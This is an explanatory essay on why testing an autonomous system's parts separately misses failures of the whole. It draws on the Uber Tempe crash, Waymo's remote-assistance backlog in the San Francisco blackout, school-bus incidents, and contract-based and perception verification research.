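On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system. One operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

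| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
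| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly ahead and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's training course prepared operators for such pedestrians, so the company was relying on them to handle a situation that the software could not.

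Uber's engineers had introduced the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. In this crash, the car travelled about 19 metres during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. These rules make more sense if an attentive operator is already reaching for the brake, so the software's design included an assumption about how the operator would behave.

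The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three, compared with 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) in the real crash. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent closed-course test also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking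 command takes priority, so the two systems could work together.

The operator had placed her phone near the bottom of the centre console and was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards it. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, without incident. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

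Uber banned phones and told operators to keep their hands and feet close to the controls. But it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance.

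About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber decided that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change also removed someone who could have watched the road and might have objected to the driver's use of the phone.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The NTSB called her longest glance deliberate, but it also described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Premise D fails whether or not "complacency" is the right word for her choice to watch television at work, because she did not do what Uber's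 safety plan required.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the automated system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond quickly to an alert, but in the crash the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Replacing the person with a simulated one

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a randomised study released in 2025 by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about scripted operators. It involved people asking a large language model (LLM) for medical advice, with no autonomous machine, but it tested whether a simulated person can replace a real one.

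The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as treating the problem at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure.

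In the conversations, people often left out details the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. In terms of the four premises, the models did well on the inputs tested (A), but real users sent them different inputs (B) and did not use the answers as expected (D).

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users, language models instructed to play the patient. With the advice-giving models' help, these simulated users identified a relevant condition in about 61 per cent of cases. They did not predict the failures that occurred with real people, so a developer who relied on this test would have seen that some information gets lost in conversation but would have greatly underestimated how much.

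The participants were acting out written descriptions, and people who are actually ill might explain their symptoms better or worse. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Neither limitation makes the simulated users a better substitute for real participants, since both groups had the same descriptions and models.

Greg Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that military testers treat the human and the machine together as the system under test. This raises practical problems, which are best discussed with the other methods for testing whole systems.

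### When operators rescue the machine

Leaving people out of a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. In December 2019, for example, Starliner's software missed the burn to reach orbit, and controllers in Houston put the capsule into orbit by hand.

Dempsey and colleagues explain that rescuing the capsule with a manual burn required several commands to synchronize its sequencers. Interference kept interrupting the satellite link, so the controllers could not get all the commands through before the engines fired. The capsule therefore began the burn pointing its solar panels at the sun instead of pointing its main engines in the right direction, and used extra propellant. The controllers stopped the burn once the capsule was high enough to be safe. About one orbit later they commanded another, which worked.

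These controllers were unusually well prepared. They had helped to design the automation, and they controlled the file that specified the sequencers' actions. They had practised with the flight software in a simulator, where they looked for the automation's weaknesses and rehearsed cases in which it failed. Training had also convinced them that someone in the control room should specialise in following the automation, so they gave that job to an existing position. Dempsey and his co-authors were describing their own team's success, but it seems unlikely that an untrained team could have done the same.

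Bainbridge argued that people taking over from automation need practice, current knowledge of the system and enough time, not that they always fail. Starliner's controllers had at least the first two, so their experience supports her argument as much as it counts against it. The Uber operator had passed a three-week course, but after that her job was mostly to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene.

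Accident reports also give a one-sided picture of operators. Investigators study the flights on which pilots lost control, but a crew that recovers may leave little more than a maintenance entry. The NTSB describes the earlier Lion Air flight in detail only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Nobody can tell from such cases whether operators prevent more accidents than they cause. To find out for a particular machine, testers have to watch its operators deal with its failures.

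## When a few remote operators serve many vehicles

The flight controllers who rescued Starliner had one capsule to look after. A company with a thousand driverless taxis wants far fewer than a thousand remote operators, so its operators answer whichever car calls next. Sharing operators couples the cars, because a question from one car can delay the answer to another, even if the two never meet or exchange a signal. A test of one car with one operator misses this coupling, even if it uses a real car and a real operator.

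Remote operators can fail when too many cars need help at once, and hiring more operators helps only with this problem. An operator with plenty of time can still misjudge a situation, and one with sound judgement can still fail if the view of the scene is poor or commands take too long to reach the brakes.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant operator responds to a vehicle's request for help or gives it advice while the vehicle keeps control. The shuttle's operator does this when she approves a way around the parked van. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes the vehicle directly.

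In February 2026, US senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use remote staff. His office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven use remote assistance, and all but Tesla stressed that their staff do not drive the cars. Tesla told Markey that its operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h).

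Waymo explained that its driving software contacts remote staff when it needs help, and that they do not watch cars and wait for trouble, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. A remote agent contacted this way starts each request with no situation awareness because she has not seen what led up to it, whereas an operator on board can lose situation awareness during a long trip.

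None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. The others reported average one-way latencies ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was operating about 1,000 driverless taxis.

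Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote operator for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that a sharp rise in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

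Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, nearly five hours after the outage began. In a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, it counted 1,593 times during the peak of the outage when a car stopped for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled taxis is almost certainly a count of stops, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city and one car could stop several times.

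At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A car waiting at one junction could therefore slow the response to a firefighter across town who was trying to move a different car.

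The blackout may also have weakened the cars' connection to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile networks and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote operators. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson wrote that its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*. In an account published the next day, Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention connectivity.

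Both explanations could be true. If a bad connection lengthens each exchange, the same number of operators can answer fewer requests. Outsiders cannot work out how much each problem contributed, partly because Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many operators it has for each car.

### A thousand cars and forty agents

A backlog can form even when every car and every operator works properly. Suppose 40 operators serve a fleet of 1,000 cars. Each operator can answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 80. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 40 requests a minute, and a car almost always gets an answer within 30 seconds.

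In a blackout, each moving car asks for help 0.12 times a minute, or about once every eight minutes. If all 1,000 cars are moving, they send 120 requests a minute. The agents answer 80, so about 40 more cars are left waiting at junctions after the first minute. But a waiting car makes no new requests, so as the queue grows, requests arrive more slowly. If M is the number of cars still moving, the queue settles when

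0.12 × M = 80

This gives M = 667, which leaves 333 cars stopped. The average wait is the number of stopped cars divided by the number of answers per minute, 333 ÷ 80, or about four minutes. The queue forms quickly, with about 240 cars stopped after ten minutes and about 305 after twenty.

A tester who drives one car to a dark traffic light and has a real agent respond to its request for help will measure a 30-second wait. Repeating the test a thousand times, one car at a time, gives the same result. Even a test with many cars can miss the longer waits of a larger fleet. In the table below, 40 agents serve fleets of three sizes.

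| Cars in the fleet | Requests per minute on an ordinary day | Cars stopped in a blackout | Average wait in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 28 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 40 | 333 | 4 minutes |
| 1,500 | 60 | 833 | 10 minutes |

In both larger fleets, 667 cars keep moving, because that number depends on the agents and on how often each car requests help. Every car added beyond 667 joins the queue. A company could get through a blackout with 500 cars without trouble, then add 1,000 more without hiring more agents. It would notice nothing wrong on ordinary days, when the agents still have time to spare.

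Waymo's history seems to have been similar. The company set up its confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began "refining them to match our current scale".

The backlog in the example is an interaction failure. Each car follows its specification by stopping and asking for help when unsure, and each agent answers at the specified rate. But the staffing plan relies on the interface assumption that cars will need help at different times, and a blackout presents the same problem to all of them at once.

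A real backlog could be worse than the calculation suggests. In the example, a car drives off as soon as it gets its answer. But in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Operators have to free the blocking taxi first, which is difficult if their software treats every car as independent. Smith also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral, though he presented this as speculation about Waymo.

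### Whether the cars or the company failed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

Waymo's filing supports him. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the long stops, which they probably would not have done if their software had been faulty. The event was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US government, told Axios that "California loses power all the time".

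But the cars' design contributed to the problem by making them send operators requests about traffic lights they could usually handle, and by letting some of them wait in the middle of traffic. Several companies, including Waymo, later told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with an operator in time. According to Smith, a car that instead pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not arguably does not qualify as level 4, the industry's term for a vehicle that can drive itself within set limits without a human to fall back on.

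In the invented example, the company could clear the backlog by employing at least 57 agents or by making the cars request help about a third less often. Waymo announced a way to reduce such requests. Its director of product management told the hearing that it can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described a system for prioritizing urgent problems and more training for its hotline staff, but declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

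Reducing requests shortens queues but removes a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. The instructions also have to reach the cars, which may be difficult if the blackout has disrupted the mobile network.

Other changes may add to the operators' work. When Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 because of problems in freeway construction zones, the remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter one, according to the recall report from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). A company that keeps giving its remote staff new tasks has to recalculate how many staff it needs, even if each task works well when tested separately.

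### Wrong answers about school buses

From September 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended. More agents would not necessarily have helped. Official documents give different explanations for different cases.

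NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove on after stopping for school buses in the autumn of 2025. The explanation concerns only software. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

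This was a coupling between two parts of the software. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method might have looked like an improvement when tested alone. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. The recall report does not mention remote staff.

A remote agent did play a part in an incident on 12 January 2026, after the update. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also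 passed the bus. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

The car stopped correctly but drove on after a human operator gave it a wrong answer. In a test of the software alone, a scripted operator who always answers correctly would have kept the car stopped.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. There is also a more general problem. A car asks for help when its software is unsure, so it is often poorly placed to recognise a wrong answer. The safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions that operators receive. As with a human who monitors automation, a manufacturer cannot multiply the error rates of the operator and the software as if they were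 independent.

Markey's staff also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas, where Waymo requires only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan, so the overseas arrangement does not explain the error. A slow connection is an unlikely cause because the bus and the car were both standing still.

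The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not describe what the agent could see, so it is too early to call this a failure of judgement. A careful agent could have given the same answer if the flashing lights were hard to see on the screen. The agency is also investigating other cases in Austin, including one on 14 January, but has not attributed them to remote staff.

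On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's update, the recall's remedy, had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March. The query was still open on 20 November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents, which could involve the software, the remote staff or both.

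Capacity and judgement can also affect each other. Suppose the 40 agents in the blackout example hurry and take 20 seconds per request instead of 30. They can now answer 120 requests a minute, and the long queue disappears. But if hurrying also raises their error rate from 1 answer in 1,000 to 1 in 200, wrong answers rise from about 5 an hour to about 35. This would look like an improvement in a test that measured only waiting times. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the agent in Michigan was hurried.

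### When the operator drives

A remote driver needs an up-to-date picture and quick control much more than a remote adviser does. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds for staff in the US. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters to a stationary car waiting for advice, while the queue in the example adds more than three and a half minutes.

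In remote driving, the delay is part of the steering and braking loop. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 4.5 metres a second. If signals take 300 milliseconds each way and the operator needs a second to react, the car moves about 7 metres between the camera recording an obstacle and the brakes receiving the command. At the shuttle's usual speed of 10 metres per second, the distance would be 16 metres. Tesla's speed limit is a sensible precaution because it shortens this distance, though it does not remove the delay.

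NHTSA's crash data include two crashes of Tesla vehicles under remote driving, one in July 2025 and one in January 2026. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell whether two crashes is a high or low number. It also gave Markey no latency figures, so they cannot calculate how old the camera image was when an operator acted on it. A slow link, a blind spot in the cameras or a bad decision can cause the same collision. The software's ability to reject bad advice also gives no protection during remote driving unless the software can override the operator.

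Remote driving also reduces capacity, because an operator driving one car cannot answer requests from others. Suppose that in the blackout example, 10 of the 40 agents are busy driving stranded cars out of junctions. The other 30 can answer 60 requests a minute, enough to keep 500 cars moving instead of 667. In a test with one stranded car, the manoeuvre would look successful, because the test would not include the cars it delays.

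## Whether exact specifications can make separate testing enough

Many of the failures described so far, such as Starliner's clock error and Waymo's backlog, began with an interface assumption that nobody had written down or checked. A defender of separate testing can therefore blame the specifications. On this view, if engineers state exactly what each part needs and delivers, and prove that these statements fit together, they can test each part alone and still know that the whole is safe.

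### Contracts and the assume-guarantee rule

A contract is a specification that states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. The idea began in software. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Bertrand Meyer promoted "design by contract" for software libraries, and engineers later proposed contracts for systems with physical parts.

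Suppose the shuttle must never hit a pedestrian who steps into the road at least 30 metres ahead, and its makers divide the job between two parts.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight; speed of at most 10 metres per second | A stop command within 0.5 seconds |
| Brake | Dry road; speed of at most 10 metres per second; at least 25 metres of clear road when the command arrives | A stop within 20 metres of the command |

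In half a second the shuttle covers at most 5 metres, so at least 25 metres remain when the command arrives. The detector's guarantee therefore supplies the clear road that the brake assumes, and the shuttle stops with at least 5 metres to spare. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and in general it needs four things to be true:

1. The first part meets its contract.
2. The second part meets its contract.
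3. For everything a part assumes, either another part guarantees it or the surroundings of the whole vehicle provide it.
4. The guarantees together imply that the whole is safe.

Engineers can establish the first two by testing each part alone. The other two concern the whole vehicle, but engineers can check them with only arithmetic and logic before building it. That check supplies premise C, the step from sound parts to a safe whole. The contracts also specify which inputs testers have to cover for premise B. For the brake, these are dry roads and speeds up to 10 metres per second.

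No part of the shuttle guarantees daylight or a dry road, so both become assumptions in the contract for the whole vehicle. The proof no longer applies if it rains, so the makers must either keep the shuttle in its depot or write a contract for wet roads.

*Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for working with contracts, gives the general condition for designing parts independently. The composition of the parts' contracts must refine the top-level requirement, meaning that it guarantees at least as much as the requirement does and assumes no more.

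Contracts can be formally compatible and still be useless because nothing can meet them. Suppose the brake must stop the shuttle from 10 metres per second within 15 metres, but must never slow it by more than 3 metres per second squared, because passengers may be standing. Stopping within 15 metres requires at least 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3, metres per second squared, so no brake can meet both requirements. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), which restates the theory in a program that checks mathematical proofs, warns that composing contradictory contracts can produce one that nobody can implement. Testing the brake separately does help in this case, because every real brake will fail the test.

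### When each part relies on the other

In a feedback loop, each part's specification assumes that the other part works. The shuttle's camera can locate the lane as long as the steering keeps the shuttle in it, and the steering can do that as long as the camera locates the lane. Both statements remain true when the shuttle has left the road and the camera cannot locate the lane, so they do not prove that the shuttle stays on the road.

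Adding time to the contracts solves the problem. Suppose the camera guarantees an accurate report now if the shuttle has stayed in its lane until now, and the steering guarantees that the shuttle will be in its lane a tenth of a second from now if every report so far has been accurate. If the shuttle starts in its lane, the first report is accurate, so the shuttle is still in its lane a tenth of a second later and the next report is accurate too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither part can be the first to fail.

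The same repair fails for some kinds of promise. Two shuttles facing each other at a junction might each have a contract to cross eventually, provided the other eventually crosses. If both wait forever, neither has broken its contract. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published an early rule for this kind of reasoning in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981). In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport explained why circular assumptions are sound for promises that something bad never happens but can fail for promises that something good eventually happens.

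### Better limits for the weaving shuttle

The shuttle that weaved even though its sensor, computer and actuator each met their limit of 0.15 seconds shows that a contract has to be based on the limit for the total delay, d. With K = 4 per second, the shuttle's swings die out only if K × d stays below about 1.57, so d must stay below 0.393 seconds. If the engineers start from that figure and allow each part 0.13 seconds, the total delay is at most 0.39 seconds and K × d is at most 1.56, just inside the limit.

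Three separate timing tests are now enough to show that the swings die out, before anyone assembles the shuttle, because the engineers derived the limit for each part from an analysis of the whole loop.

However, the proof covers only the requirement the engineers specified. At K × d = 1.56, the swings shrink by about 2 per cent per cycle, so they take almost a minute to halve, which is too long for passengers' comfort. If the swings must at least halve in each cycle, a limit of 0.10 seconds per part is enough, because it lowers K × d to 1.2.

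The proof also assumes that only the three parts cause delay. If the network connecting them adds 3 milliseconds, K × d rises to 1.572 and the swings grow again, though very slowly.

### What aircraft and car makers still test together

Modular certification puts this reasoning into practice. On many modern aircraft, several functions share one computer, whose operating system gives each program its own memory and share of processor time. DO-297, guidance published in 2005 by the aviation standards body RTCA, lets a manufacturer get such a computer accepted once and reuse the evidence on other aircraft. But it also calls for accepting each program on the computer, the computer with all its programs together, and the complete installation in the aircraft.

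Car makers have a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. A supplier can develop a component, such as a microcontroller, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the car maker has to check those assumptions against the real design. If one is wrong, either the component or the car has to change. The standard still requires tests of the software on its hardware, of the assembled system, and of the vehicle. The Ariane project reused a component in much the same way but skipped the check of assumptions, which a written limit on horizontal speed would have made easy.

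*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes testing single modules with complete test suites, which every correct program passes and every faulty program fails. Because a program can have endless possible inputs, the method first groups them into classes that the program should treat alike. This reduces the program to a finite diagram of states, and the method then generates tests that expose any deviation from the diagram. The guarantee holds only under certain hypotheses, such as a maximum number of states in the code, but engineers who have the source code can check these. Passing the tests then amounts to a proof that the software is correct, and current avionics rules already accept formal methods as evidence.

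Even so, Eder and colleagues follow their module tests with system tests, mostly in simulation and partly on the real machine. Their example, a controller for a driverless freight train, shows why. The controller calculates when to brake from a fixed deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. From its top speed of 22 metres per second, the train should stop in 242 metres. If wet leaves on the rails reduce the deceleration to 0.8, it needs about 302 metres and overshoots by about 60 metres. The software's calculation is correct for the deceleration it assumes, but even a complete test of the software can't show whether the train will achieve that deceleration on the actual rails.

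### Contracts for learned perception

The shuttle's detector had a short contract because the example didn't define what counts as a pedestrian, which is the hard part. Developers train neural networks to find pedestrians because nobody can write down a rule that picks them out of an image. Existing standards don't solve this problem. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most of these standards say little about autonomy or uncertainty, and that engineers could not yet turn them into formal specifications that a program could check.

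One way around this is to specify how wrong the network may be instead of what it should detect. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on such "perception contracts", which bound the network's error tightly enough to prove that the closed loop is safe. Engineers must then show that the network stays within the bound, which they can do only by measurement.

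In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first measured the errors and then calculated their effect on the vehicle. They studied an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities from 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead, the network's output was correct 67.5 per cent of the time, showed a heading to the left 30.4 per cent of the time and showed a heading to the right 2.1 per cent of the time.

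They combined this table with simple models of the controller and of the aircraft's movement. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would ever stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They added a run-time guard, a set of rules that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard rejected 18 per cent of the images. After a rejection the system takes another picture, but it stops trying after ten rejections in a row.

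The published model is small enough to work through the first three moves by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has about a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within those moves, or about 0.4 per cent with the guard. No airport would accept either figure, but this was an experimental network. The calculation uses a table of perception errors to estimate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, which a test of the network alone cannot do.

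Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are representative and the conditions producing them do not change over time. Their model also assumes that the error at each move is independent of the last one, which may matter more. Glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, and errors that persist on one side do the most harm, as in the half-degree example. An aircraft needs three wrong decisions in a row to leave the taxiway in three moves, so persistent errors could make the true probability much higher than the model's estimate. The guard has the same weakness, because fog that obscures one picture will also obscure a second.

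The researchers also tried to account for the limited number of images by calculating a range for each probability, but the calculation did not finish within two hours for anything longer than the first few moves.

### Newer proofs about cameras in the loop

Later work considers the worst case instead of the average. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analysed a similar taxiing problem and assumed that the perception error takes the most harmful value within its bounds at each moment, so their analysis includes persistent errors. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the error bounds covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors in a set of test images. With bounds that covered 99.7 per cent, the aircraft could leave the runway under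 the original controller, but not under controllers with other steering settings. Engineers can therefore relax the contract for perception by changing the steering, which they would not learn by working on the network alone.

The remaining 0.32 per cent matters. If the network processed ten images a second and its errors were independent, about 47 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The proof does not cover these runs, although a single such error might not push the aircraft off the runway.

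In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use a statistical method to calculate bounds on perception error, each with a probability attached. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each. If the next run comes from the same conditions, the probability is at least 95 per cent that its largest error will be no bigger than the 95th smallest of the 99. A single bound is often too loose to prove anything, because a camera may blur at high speed and work well at low speed. Geng and colleagues therefore calculate separate bounds for different regions of speed and position. In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these bounds gave a narrower range of places the vehicle might reach than bounds that varied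 only over time.

The data came from runs of the closed loop, in which the network's earlier mistakes had already affected the vehicle's position. This answers the objection that recordings leave out a program's own errors. But it means the engineers had to run the whole system to write the contract for one of its parts.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep a perception network in the analysis and replace only the camera. Their case is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The camera's stand-in is a second, small network that generates the image the camera would record at any given distance, under a range of physical conditions such as lighting. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to find a run that fails or prove that none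 exists, whatever images the stand-in generates. They also applied their method to an older greyscale stand-in, a case that an earlier team led by Feiyang Cai had only partly resolved.

| Stand-in for the camera | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older | Cai's team | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, older | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
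| Colour, new | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. This is fast progress on a problem that looked intractable a few years ago, but the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the greyscale result took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

For the colour version, the researchers replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler type that is easier to analyse. In a side test, a large network of the original type measured distances more than twice as accurately as the simpler one. However, the method could verify only 10 cells with the large network in about ten hours, compared with 120 with the simpler one. A manufacturer that requires proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate detector.

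Akinwande and colleagues also point out that their guarantees hold only for the stand-in. They trained it on simulated images, and no proof connects it to a real camera. It is more sophisticated than the emulated brake but has the same limitation. A better likeness makes the result more informative, and theirs scores 0.82 on one standard measure of image structure, against 0.49 for an older colour stand-in. Someone still has to compare it with a real camera.

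To make that comparison, Peper and colleagues measure how often the network makes each error in one environment, allow a range around each figure, and prove a minimum probability of safety for every system whose error rates fall within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how confident they can be that the network's error rates there also fall within the ranges. In their experiments, which included a simulated hill-climbing car, the method could tell familiar conditions from changed ones.

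The overall confidence figure is the median across all the situations the car can be in, because rarely visited situations would otherwise lower it. A median can be high even if confidence is poor in nearly half the situations. A shuttle could therefore pass such a check because confidence is high on the open road, yet still be unfit for the street outside a school. The formal guarantee uses a stricter method.

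### Physical paths and people outside the contracts

A proof that combines contracts covers only the quantities that appear in them and assumes that nothing else has an effect. The contract for the shuttle's brake does not mention the temperature of the motor beside it, so the proof in effect assumes that the motor's heat does not matter. Someone who suspects otherwise can add a temperature limit to the contract and test for it. Mars Polar Lander's programmers could have learned about the false signals from the legs from a contract, but only if its author had already connected the leg tests with the engine-shutdown software.

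Contracts make such omissions easier to find, since an engineer can ask about each assumption on the list, but they don't help with a path that nobody has listed. Running the assembled machine can reveal such a path, because the heat reaches the brake even if nobody has thought of it.

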